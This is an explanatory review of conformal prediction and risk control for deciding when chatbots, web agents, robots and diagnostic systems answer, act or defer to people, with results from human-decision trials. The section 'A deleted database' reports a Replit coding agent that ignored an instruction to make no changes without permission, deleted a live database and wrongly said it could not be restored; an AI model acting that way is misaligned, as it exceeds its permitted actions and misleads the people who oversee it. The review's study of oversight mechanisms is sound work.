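A list of a dozen possible answers is little use to someone asking a chatbot a question. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed conformal abstention, in which the system either gives one answer or declines to answer. The model answers the question several times and compares the answers. If too few match, the system replies that it doesn't know.

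The threshold for "too few" comes from risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the rate of missed options. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal. If the questions are exchangeable, the system will on average answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of all questions, including those it refuses. The error rate among the questions it does answer can be higher than ε, as it can among singletons in conformal prediction.

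In tests, the method kept the error rate within the limit. On a dataset with long answers, it also declined to answer much less often than a rule based on token probabilities.

Agreement between samples is a weak sign that an answer is correct when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose that for eight of 100 calibration questions, all ten samples give the same wrong answer. Any threshold that accepts unanimous answers also accepts those eight errors, which is too many for an ε of 0.05. The system would have to decline every question to stay within that limit.

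Disagreement among samples is ambiguous too. If someone asks when the museum opens, the samples may differ because the model lacks reliable information about the opening hours or because it's unclear which museum the person means. In the second case, asking which museum would be more useful than declining.

### Asking for clarification before answering

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues adapted Conf-Gen to decide when a chatbot should ask the user for clarification. A language model scores the clarity of the user's question from 0 to 1. If the score passes the threshold, the chatbot answers. Otherwise it asks for clarification, rewrites the question to include the reply, and scores the new version. In one of their examples, "How do I bake a cake?" becomes a question about a low-sugar chocolate cake after one exchange. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−ε, the question is unambiguous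 by the time the chatbot answers it, but it does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

The researchers tested the method on ClariQ, a collection of recorded conversations in which people clarify an ambiguous question over three exchanges. They removed conversations with uninformative replies such as "I don't know", which left 316 of 498, and used half of these for calibration and half for testing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote and scored the questions. The researchers then shortened the conversations so that equal groups needed zero, one, two or three clarifications, an average of 1.5. The paper reports this average as 2.5, which is the average number of versions of the question, including the first.

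For a 90% target, the program sets the threshold to the lowest clarity score at which at least 144 of the 158 calibration conversations end with a clear question.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues plot the results for a range of coverage targets. Coverage on the test conversations met the target, and the chatbot asked for more clarifications as the target rose, but it did not simply ask for as many as it could. With only 158 test conversations, a measured coverage of 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

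The setup makes the task easier than a live conversation. The program counts the last version of each question as clear and every earlier version as ambiguous, so a chatbot that asks for every recorded clarification always succeeds. A live conversation has no last turn that is known to be clear. The setup also leaves out 37% of the original conversations, the ones in which asking did little good. Exchangeability holds only if users give informative replies and bring the same mix of easy and hard cases as in the test.

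The clarity score is also questionable, because it measures how specific a question is, and a question can be broad without being ambiguous. The scoring model's instructions give "Why is the sky blue?" as an example that should score 0.39. If calibration put the threshold at 0.5, the chatbot would ask for clarification before answering a question that hardly anyone would misunderstand. The guarantee would still hold, since it limits only how often the chatbot fails to ask when it should.

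### Agents that browse the web

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also applied Conf-Gen to WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 real websites, such as reserving a hotel or finding a research paper. They dropped tasks that logins, advertisements or blocks on automated visitors prevented the system from attempting, which left 542. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted each task up to ten times and estimated after each attempt how much of the task it had completed. The system collects attempts until an estimate passes the threshold. With probability at least 1−ε, the collection contains a successful attempt.

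A single attempt succeeded in about 60% of tasks. Conf-Gen could guarantee a success rate above 65% with fewer than two attempts per task on average, and nearly 80% with more attempts. With about 108 test tasks, the margin of error is around nine percentage points, so the smaller gain is uncertain. GPT-4.1 judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Earlier researchers had tested this kind of automatic judge thoroughly, but strictly speaking the guarantee applies to the judge's verdict, not the user's view.

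A guarantee that a set of attempts includes a successful one is of little use on a live website. If the first attempt books the wrong hotel, a correct second attempt doesn't bring the money back. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore suggest having the agent make its attempts in a simulated environment and show the user the resulting plans. The user would then choose one plan, or none, every time.

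Browsing adds sources of error that can't be detected from the model's own confidence. Lin and colleagues point out that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments. If a search tool returns an outdated price, the agent may still assign high confidence to its next step. Calibration runs will include some of these failures, so the threshold accounts for how often they happen, but the score can't show which new run contains one.

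In their measurements, averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A threshold that meets its target on average across all steps could therefore miss the right option too often near the end, when the agent may be about to submit an order or send a message. KnowNo reduces this problem by scoring each job by its worst step and calibrating on those scores.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether an intervention at that moment would change the outcome, not on the probability of failure. A conformal threshold would make an agent ask when it is very likely to fail, even if no answer from the user could prevent the failure.

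### Groups of models that act or defer

In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on the current answer or continues the debate. If it is still unsure after the last round, it defers to a person. The user sets a wrong-action budget, which is the largest share of all questions that the system may act on and get wrong.

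Wang and colleagues estimate how reliable the group is in situations like the current one. Ordinary conformal prediction would use one threshold for every question, and its guarantee would hold only on average.

1. Average the three models' probabilities for each answer. Record the probability of the top answer and its lead over the second.
2. Find the 128, 256 or 512 calibration questions with the most similar pair of numbers in the same round, and compute the share that the group answered correctly.
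3. Subtract an allowance for the differences between those questions and the new one, and another for chance variation in the sample.
4. Act if the result is high enough for the budget.

With the paper's settings, the second allowance is about 0.08 even for 512 neighbours, so a group with a perfect record on all 512 gets a reliability of at most 0.92. The method also reserves five percentage points of the budget for other sources of error, so the system can act only if the user accepts a budget of at least about 12.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models were wrong about 5% of the time after the final round. Any budget that lets the system act on these questions is therefore at least two and a half times the error rate it would have if it never deferred.

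The measured results were much better than the guarantee. On the benchmarks where the system acted, it answered up to 84% of questions without a person, with an accuracy of up to 96%, and used only 9 to 12% of its wrong-action budget. The low use is partly by design, because Wang and colleagues used training data to choose the budget that gave the most automation while wrong actions used no more than a tenth of it. They also report that simple confidence thresholds, tuned separately for each task, selected answers of similar quality. The advantage of their method is that the user can state the acceptable risk in advance.

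Besides exchangeability, the guarantee assumes that reliability doesn't vary between similar situations by more than the first allowance, and that the two recorded numbers don't leave out too much information about whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can expose a violation of these assumptions but can't prove that they hold. In the benchmarks, the right answer is always among the printed choices, which avoids the main difficulty with free text.

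### Permission prompts in deployed agents

There seems to be no public record of a general-purpose agent in everyday use that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe their clarification and web tests as the first to offer conformal guarantees for those tasks, and both used benchmark data. Commercial agents generally decide when to ask permission by following rules about types of action. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, lets users specify which commands it may run freely, which need approval and which it may never run.

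A rule that an agent must ask before deleting anything applies even when the agent is certain that deleting a folder is the right action. A conformal threshold would not make the agent ask in that case, because it depends on doubt about which action is right, not on what the action could do. It would also need a calibration set, which is hard to build for an agent whose users may ask it to do almost anything.

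### Lung cancer slides

Medical image analysis suits conformal prediction better, because the possible answers are often few and known in advance. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that classifies microscope slides of lung tumours as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The system reports the subtype if the prediction set contains only one, and leaves the case to a pathologist if the set contains both.

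TRUECAM has three parts. The first is conformal prediction, with the usual score of 1 minus the model's confidence. The second is a change to the neural network that helps it recognise images unlike its training data. The third is a filter that discards ambiguous pieces of a slide, such as areas of inflammation or normal tissue, before the network classifies the rest.

The main test used 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing, with one slide per patient. The results are averages over many random splits and 20 trained models. The table shows them for a standard image network at a coverage target of 95%. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of about 90% for the network with the two other improvements but without conformal prediction, and the middle row follows from that figure.

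| System | Wrong subtype, of 89 patients | Left to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 14 | 0 |
| Improved network, no deferral | about 9 | 0 |
| Full TRUECAM | fewer than 4 | about 15 |

Roughly half of the reduction in errors therefore comes from a better classifier and half from deferral. The system leaves about 17% of the slides, from 15 patients, to pathologists. The improved network would have classified about five of these patients wrongly and ten correctly. Among the 74 patients who get a definite answer, about 5% get the wrong one, close to the 6% expected from dividing ε by the share of singletons.

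At a stricter target of 99% coverage, TRUECAM's errors fall to about one in 89 patients, but more than half of the patients would go to a pathologist. Zhang and colleagues report that at this target the improved network without the filter gave a single correct answer for seven more patients than a rival method did, an increase of 23.4%. This implies a single correct answer for about 37 of the 89 patients, and adding the filter did not raise that number.

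A target can also be too loose for a good model. TITAN, one of the larger pathology models tested, had an error rate below 5% on its own. With a 95% coverage target, conformal prediction lowered its coverage by returning empty sets, so the system gave no answer in cases where the model would usually have been right.

TRUECAM can also receive a slide for which neither answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues added slides of non-cancerous lung tissue until these made up half the test cases. Without a check for unsuitable slides, coverage fell to 47.7%, about half the 95% target, because the right answer for them was never among the options. A detector set to catch 98% of these slides raised coverage to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. If those also go to pathologists, the pathologists' share could reach about 30%.

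All these results come from stored slides with known diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues did not test how pathologists work with the system, including whether they would diagnose the deferred cases correctly or overrule a definite answer that was wrong.

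## How far does asking limit damaging actions?

The best argument for asking first is that it prevents wrong actions. A robot that asks which bowl to heat avoids microwaving the metal one, whereas an inspection afterwards only finds the damage. The user also sets the failure rate in advance and doesn't have to trust the model's confidence scores, because coverage holds however poor they are. In the kitchen tests by Ren and colleagues, asking cut the share of wrong plans from 38% to 13%.

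But ε limits only how often the robot fails over all its tasks. It doesn't limit the error rate among the actions nobody checks, or how much damage an error does. Both matter to someone who lets a robot use a microwave unsupervised.

### Errors among unassisted actions

Suppose a robot with ε = 0.1 handles 1,000 tasks. In 300 of them its prediction set contains a single action, so it acts alone, and in the other 700 it asks a person. The coverage guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 sets to omit the correct action. All 100 could be among the single-action sets, in which case a third of the robot's unassisted actions would be wrong.

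The general limit follows from adding up the misses. Let s be the share of tasks with a singleton and m the error rate among singletons. Wrong singletons make up a share s × m of all tasks. The other misses come from empty sets and from larger sets without the right option, and their share can't be negative. So s × m is at most ε, and

error rate among singletons ≤ ε / s.

Subtracting the share e of empty sets gives the tighter limit (ε − e)/s, which is exact when there are only two possible answers. With four or five possible answers, the true rate can lie anywhere between zero and the limit. In the example, the rate would be zero if all 100 misses fell in larger sets, where the person halts the robot.

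A user can estimate the limit without knowing any of the right answers, by counting the singletons and empty sets in a batch of new tasks. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting this estimate for every ε before choosing one. They found it noisy at large ε, probably because there were many empty sets and few singletons. In one of their tests, on 1,055 chemical compounds, no setting produced singletons for more than about 40% of the compounds, so a person would have had to judge at least 60% of them.

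The total number of wrong unassisted actions is still at most about 100 in 1,000 tasks. That limit is useful to a user who counts broken dishes per month, but less useful to one who watches the robot pick up a bowl without asking, because 33% of such actions may be wrong. Halving ε halves the allowed total, but it also makes the sets larger. If that cuts the number of singletons from 300 to 150, up to a third of the unassisted actions can still be wrong.

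*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a nonconformity score that produces more singletons, often reducing the share of other sets by a large fraction, such as 20%, while only slightly increasing average set size. In the example, a 20% reduction would eliminate 140 of the 700 questions and lower the limit from 33% to 23%. The allowance of 100 misses would stay the same, though, and a person might have caught a mistake in some of those 140 tasks.

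Coverage also counts a halted task the same as a damaging action. A robot that halts harmlessly in 90 of 1,000 tasks and does damage in 10 has the same 90% coverage as one that halts harmlessly in 10 and does damage in 90.

### When the model is confident and wrong

Ren and colleagues designed KnowNo because language models tend to hallucinate confidently, giving high probability to plausible but false output. A confidence cut-off catches such an error only if a second option also passes it. If the model gives 0.97 to heating the metal bowl and 0.02 to heating the plastic one, only the metal bowl passes the cut-off of 0.21 from the earlier example, and the robot heats it without asking.

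Suppose the model gives the right option a confidence of 0.01 or less in 4% of tasks, and gives nearly all the rest to one wrong option. If ε is 0.1, the threshold can exclude the right option in all of these tasks and still meet the 90% coverage target. The robot then makes 40 confident errors in 1,000 tasks without asking about any of them.

To catch some of these errors, the user has to set ε below 0.04. The cut-off then drops to 0.01 or lower, and the robot asks whenever the model gives a second option at least that much confidence. It would ask about hundreds of tasks that the model had right to catch a few that it had wrong. A safeguard that asks fewer unnecessary questions needs information other than the model's confidence, such as how unfamiliar the scene is or what the action could destroy.

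### No guarantee for every kind of case

Average coverage can also hide failures concentrated in one group, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient whose doctor forecasts how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The patient would want conditional coverage, which means at least 95% coverage for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

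Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the measurements are continuous, a new patient almost never matches an earlier one exactly, so the data can't rule out that the new patient is an exception to the pattern among similar patients. A method that must allow for such exceptions everywhere produces intervals of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the outcome more generally as a trivial prediction set.

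A robot with five options could use a trivial method: keep all five with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, whatever the scene. This gives exactly 90% coverage in every scene, as long as one of the options is right, but the robot would ask a person every time.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1−ε in every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. An ordinary method can meet it if its overall error level is ε × g, because even if all its misses fall in one group of size g, that group's miss rate is at most ε. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the overall coverage has to be 99.5%. A robot would then need 199 calibration cases before it could act alone, and it would ask far more often. Barber and colleagues prove, for numerical predictions, that essentially no method gives narrower intervals than this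 one if the groups can be arbitrary.

Choosing a limited number of groups in advance and calculating a separate threshold for each does work. The robot's owner could separate tasks that involve heat from tasks that only move plates. Coverage then holds within each group. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain that each group can also have its own ε. With ε at 0.01 for heat and 0.2 for plates, the formula requires at least 99 calibration tasks with heat but only four with plates. If one household task in 20 involves heat, the owner has to record about 2,000 household tasks to find 99 with heat, or set up scenes specially.

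Coverage within the heat group is still an average, so it could be high even if the robot fails with every metal bowl. The owner can divide the group again by material, but each division needs more calibration cases and must be based on something the robot can observe before acting. This rules out a group for tasks in which the model is confidently wrong.

Another option is to make assumptions about the data, as the act-or-defer method of Wang, Xie and colleagues does to get its more local guarantee.

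### When some errors cost more than others

Group thresholds let the user be stricter about dangerous tasks, but within a group, breaking a microwave still counts the same as misplacing a bowl. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a form of risk control, the method behind conformal abstention, that lets the user assign any loss to an outcome.

Let λ be the setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, such as the threshold on the nonconformity score. For each calibration case i, L_i(λ) is the loss the system would cause at that setting, and B is the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

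(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + B) / (N + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is now the average loss per task that the user accepts. If no setting satisfies this, the system uses the most cautious one, which here means asking every time.

The extra B stands in for the new task's loss, which is still unknown. If that loss were known, the user could choose a λ at which all N+1 losses average at most ε. By exchangeability, the new task is equally likely to be any of the N+1, so its expected loss at that setting would also be at most ε. Using B instead of the unknown loss can only make the choice more cautious. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is identical to ordinary conformal prediction. In a test on images of gut polyps, the researchers set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that the system missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the system missed 9.87% on average.

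The proof requires that the loss never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Damage from unassisted actions violates this condition because the robot also asks when its set is empty, and more caution can add an option to an empty set. In the two-bowl scene, the set was empty at an ε of 0.30 and the robot asked, but at the more cautious 0.25 it heated the plastic bowl without asking. If the person had meant the metal bowl, the more cautious setting would have replaced a harmless question with a wrong action. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such a loss, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user has set.

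An easy repair in this case is to always keep the robot's top option in the set. The set is then never empty, and more caution can only turn an action into a question. For other losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each loss with the largest loss at the current setting or any more cautious one. They also propose a less strict correction, applied only to the average loss over all calibration cases, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the resulting guarantee holds only in the limit of ever larger calibration sets.

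### What a broken microwave does to the calculation

Suppose a misplaced bowl counts as a loss of 1, a broken microwave counts as a loss of 100, and the user accepts an average loss of 0.1 per task. That limit allows one misplaced bowl in every ten tasks or one broken microwave in every 1,000.

If misplaced bowls were the only concern, B would be 1 and nine calibration tasks without a loss would satisfy the formula, because 1/10 is 0.1. With the microwave, B is 100 and it takes 999 tasks without a loss. With 1,999 tasks, the calibration losses at the chosen setting can add up to 100, which allows one broken microwave or 100 misplaced bowls, but not both. With the 400 examples that Ren and colleagues used, B alone contributes 100/401, or about 0.25. That is above the 0.1 limit, so the robot has to ask every time.

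Rare losses need this many cases because a small calibration set can easily contain none of them. Suppose that at some setting the robot would break a microwave once in 500 tasks. The average loss is then 0.2, twice the limit, but there is a 45% chance that 400 calibration tasks include no such accident. In that case, a user who only averaged the recorded losses would conclude that the setting was safe.

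The extra B prevents that mistake but makes the robot ask unnecessary questions. Under some additional conditions, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss is at least ε − 2B/(N+1). With 1,999 tasks, this lower bound is 0.099 if B is 1, so the robot uses nearly all of the risk the user allows. If B is 100, the bound is zero, and the robot may be far more cautious than the user asked for. All the losses in their experiments were between 0 and 1, so those tests don't show how the method performs with rare, very large losses.

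A person can calibrate the robot without letting it damage anything, by marking how much damage each wrong option would have done. At the pace Ren and colleagues reported for single decisions, marking 999 examples would take just under four hours. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets as well as tasks, so an unlucky calibration set can lead to a higher loss.

### Testing each setting before using it

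*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee for the one calibration set that the user has. The method also works for losses that rise and fall as caution increases. It treats each possible setting as a claim that the data must support.

1. List the settings to consider, for instance 20 thresholds.
2. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that its true average loss is above ε.
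3. Calculate a p-value from the calibration set, which is an upper limit on the probability of results this good if the hypothesis were true.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the p-value is small enough, and keep the settings for which this succeeds.
5. Use any setting that remains, such as the one that asks the fewest questions.

Testing many settings increases the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ, the permitted probability of such a mistake, by the number of settings. The user can instead test the settings in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stop at the first failure, which allows each test to use the full δ. With either method, the probability is at least 1−δ that every setting that passes has an average loss of at most ε. Both methods require the calibration tasks to be independent draws from the same population as the new ones, which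 is a stronger requirement than exchangeability.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a failed task and 0 otherwise, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and there are 400 calibration tasks. A setting tested in the fixed order passes if it fails in at most 26 tasks, or 6.5%. With Bonferroni's correction for 20 settings, the limit is 21. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bonferroni version to choose when a robot asks an expert.

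For rare large losses, the greater certainty requires even more data. The table shows how many calibration tasks each method needs before any setting can pass, assuming none of the tasks causes a loss. The limit is an average loss of 0.1 per task, and Learn then Test uses the fixed order with δ = 0.01.

| Worst possible error | Cost | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced bowl | 1 | 9 | 44 |
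| Broken microwave | 100 | 999 | 4,603 |
| Serious injury | 10,000 | 99,999 | 460,515 |

The injury row applies only if the user is willing to count one injury as 10,000 misplaced bowls. Learn then Test can avoid this comparison by setting separate limits for several risks at once, for example 10% for misplaced bowls and 0.1% for broken microwaves. But it still takes thousands of accident-free tasks to establish that the 0.1% limit is met.

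### Harm that can't be undone

A limit on the average rate of harm is a poor fit for harm that the user can't accept even once. If a robot breaks the microwave in one task in 1,000, the chance of at least one breakage reaches 63% after 1,000 tasks, or 100 days at ten tasks a day, and keeps rising after that.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study the total chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent starts with no experience and learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for its chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's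 as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

The main assumption, called local generalization, is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, applying the advice for one to the other raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times d, where L is a constant.

Plaut and colleagues first show that this assumption alone isn't enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks in a share of rounds that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others, so the agent has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. With L equal to 1 and 10,000 sections, each wrong guess adds one in 40,000 to the chance of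 catastrophe on average. If the agent guesses wrongly in 500,000 of a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

The result becomes positive if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods and the agent knows which family of patterns to consider. The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action, then checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve the learning method. Training removes most of the learning method's errors, and the similarity check limits the harm from those that remain.

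This rule responds to unfamiliarity, so an agent would ask in a strange scene even if its model were 99% confident, when a confidence threshold could let it act. But the rule depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A metal bowl and a white plastic one may look almost alike to a camera, but only one is safe to heat. Unless the measure accounts for material, local generalization would hold only with a very large L, which makes the guarantee weak.

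Conformal prediction needs exchangeable cases and guarantees a stated failure rate as soon as calibration is finished, but the robot may keep asking at the same rate forever. The mentor theory doesn't need exchangeability, and in one version an adversary can even choose the situations. The theory's guarantee concerns the long run and compares the agent only with the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be as dangerous as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

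*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that also have to do useful work. An agent that only avoids catastrophe might accomplish nothing, so the paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. The agent's average shortfall per round goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help, even if some mistakes are permanent.

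Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs perfect measurements of the distance between situations, and when situations have many features, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions if one number describes a situation, and about 530,000 if ten numbers do. With ten numbers, the limit on the extra chance of catastrophe is 0.53, which offers little reassurance. They expect that giving the agent some data in advance could improve these figures considerably.

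### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He reported publicly that he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, and that it had then deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it.

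It's unclear whether a conformal threshold would have prevented this. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results, but an explanation produced afterwards doesn't measure the model's confidence before the command. There seems to be no public record of which other actions the agent considered or what probabilities it gave them. If stopping to report the problem had been almost as probable as the destructive command, a threshold would have made the agent ask, but if the command had been much more probable than any alternative, the prediction set would have contained only that command and the agent would have run it.

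A threshold would have had one advantage over Lemkin's instruction, because a separate program would have applied it, whereas the model could fail to follow the instruction. But a program can also block every destructive command on a live database until a person approves it, however confident the model is. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the code could no longer reach the live data.

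## Do people choose well when they are asked?

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person picks the right option whenever the prediction set contains it, but in experiments people often fail to pick it. Requiring approval for destructive commands depends on people in the same way, since it helps only if they reject the wrong commands.

### How human error lowers the success rate

Suppose the prediction set contains the right option in 90% of cases, and people pick the right option 90% of the time when the set contains it. If the system asks a person in every case, it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. The failure rate is then 19%, almost twice the 10% that the user accepted when setting ε.

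Human mistakes lower the success rate less when the system handles some cases alone. Let h be the share of cases in which the person chooses correctly when the set contains the right option, and let q be the share of all tasks in which the system asks and the set contains that option. The success rate is then the coverage minus (1 − h) × q. In the kitchen tests by Ren and colleagues, 87% of plans were right and the robot asked about 67% of tasks, so q was between 54% and 67%. If the person had chosen correctly only 90% of the time, between 80% and 82% of plans would have been right. The loss is larger in jobs with several questions, because human errors add up over the steps just as the model's do.

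Raising coverage does not reliably help people choose correctly, because it makes the sets larger. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of people. A perfect verifier recognises the right option whenever the set contains it, so their success rate equals the coverage. A random guesser picks an option from the set at random, so 90% coverage with two options in every set gives 45% success. Raising coverage to 95% would lower that to about 32% if every set then had three options.

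Where a real person falls between these extremes depends on the question. An owner who says which bowl they meant is close to a perfect verifier, while a doctor choosing among three possible diseases may be partly guessing. Participants in this section's experiments all answered questions of fact, so the results probably understate how well people answer questions about their own wishes.

### Sets compared with fixed lists and no help

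The best evidence that conformal sets help people comes from a randomised trial. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, paid 450 people to do one of three tasks. Some named an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, others labelled the emotion in a Reddit comment, and the rest said what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three likeliest labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told people what that coverage was.

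The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Values around 0.5 count as medium and values around 0.8 as large.

| Task | Average set size | Coverage of sets | Sets against no help | Sets against three labels | Three labels against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
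| Emotions | 2.49 | 92% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Names | 1.82 | 98% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. Since coverage was matched, Cresswell and colleagues attribute the sets' advantage over the three-label lists to their shorter average length and to the way their length showed the model's confidence.

The results are less encouraging for a system that asks a person only when several labels remain. Sets improved accuracy most when they contained a single label, and such a system never refers those cases. The unaided group also did worse on the questions for which the model produced larger sets, so the system would refer questions that people find harder too.

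In the emotion task, people shown conformal sets were right 59% of the time, although 92% of the sets contained the right label. They therefore chose correctly from at most 64% of the sets that contained it. The model's top label was right 67% of the time, so these people would have scored higher by always accepting it. The same was true in the name task, where the top label was right 91% of the time. For photos of objects, people were right more often than the model in all three groups.

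### Single suggestions and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested single suggestions, which Cresswell and colleagues did not, in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. In their online experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 photos, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, one saw the model's top label, one saw its top ten, and one saw a conformal set. The top label and top ten were shown with the model's confidence in each label, while the conformal sets were sorted by confidence but didn't display it. Anyone who disagreed with the suggestions could search the full list of labels.

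People were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with a single suggestion, 64% with ten and 66% with a set. The three displays differed little overall, but they differed more for particular kinds of image. Twelve of the 16 photos were unlike the model's training data because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. They called a photo hard if the model had little confidence in the right label.

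| Photos | Average set size | Single suggestion | Ten suggestions | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets did best on the hard photos and worst on the easy ones. Part of their advantage on the hard distorted photos comes from how the researchers chose those photos. The model's top label was wrong for 19 of the 20, so a single suggestion almost always misled people, while the sets contained the right label for 18. The sets kept that coverage by growing very large. Conformal prediction did not guarantee it, because the distorted photos were not exchangeable with the calibration photos.

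In the last row, the set did not help. People were right 52% of the time without help and 51% with a set of about 91 labels, and they did worse with either of the other displays than with no help. Unaided people found these photos easier than the hard distorted photos with smaller sets, only 24% of which they labelled correctly. A large set showed that a photo was hard for the model, but it was a poor guide to whether people would find the photo hard.

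Even on ordinary photos, people missed right labels that were in the prediction set. For hard ordinary photos with sets averaging about 52 labels, people's accuracy fell to 53%, although nine of the ten sets contained the right label. When people who were shown sets got an ordinary photo wrong, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

### Set size, speed and trust

Neither experiment clearly shows that larger sets cause more mistakes, because the model produces larger sets for harder questions. Cresswell and colleagues came closest by repeating the emotion task with the same model but a less careful calibration, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. For sets of a given size, accuracy was about the same under both calibrations, and the drop came from fewer sets with a single label.

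Sets did not reliably save time. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people shown sets were clearly faster only in the name task, by 0.9 on the same scale as before. People took longer over questions with larger sets, but people who saw no set also took longer over those questions, which suggests that much of the delay came from the questions' difficulty. In the photo experiment, people shown sets or ten suggestions took slightly longer than the others.

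The evidence on trust is mixed. People given sets by Cresswell and colleagues chose from them in 92 to 99% of cases, almost exactly the coverage shown on the screen. This doesn't prove that they knew which sets to reject, since they could have matched the average while rejecting the wrong ones. In the photo experiment, 90% of people took every answer from the set for ordinary photos, compared with 48% for distorted ones.

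Zhang and colleagues also asked how much people would pay to keep their display for another round. People would pay an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten suggestions and $1.70 for one, although sets had raised earnings the most. An earlier study by Varun Babbar and colleagues found that people trusted sets more than single suggestions, but it had only 15 people per group. According to Cresswell and colleagues, Babbar's team had also hand-picked images on which the top suggestion was wrong or the sets were small.

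### Forcing a choice or allowing an override

In both experiments, people could answer outside the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from the set, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the system. The method also sets ε to suit the expert.

1. Record how often the expert, working alone, picks each label for each true label.
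2. For any set, drop the labels outside it and scale up the shares of the rest until they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the expert's accuracy at every possible threshold from past cases, subtract an allowance for chance, and use the threshold with the highest result.

If an expert picks the right label 60% of the time and two wrong ones 30% and 10% of the time, removing the 30% label from the set raises the expected accuracy to 0.6/0.7, or 86%, while removing the 10% label raises it only to 67%.

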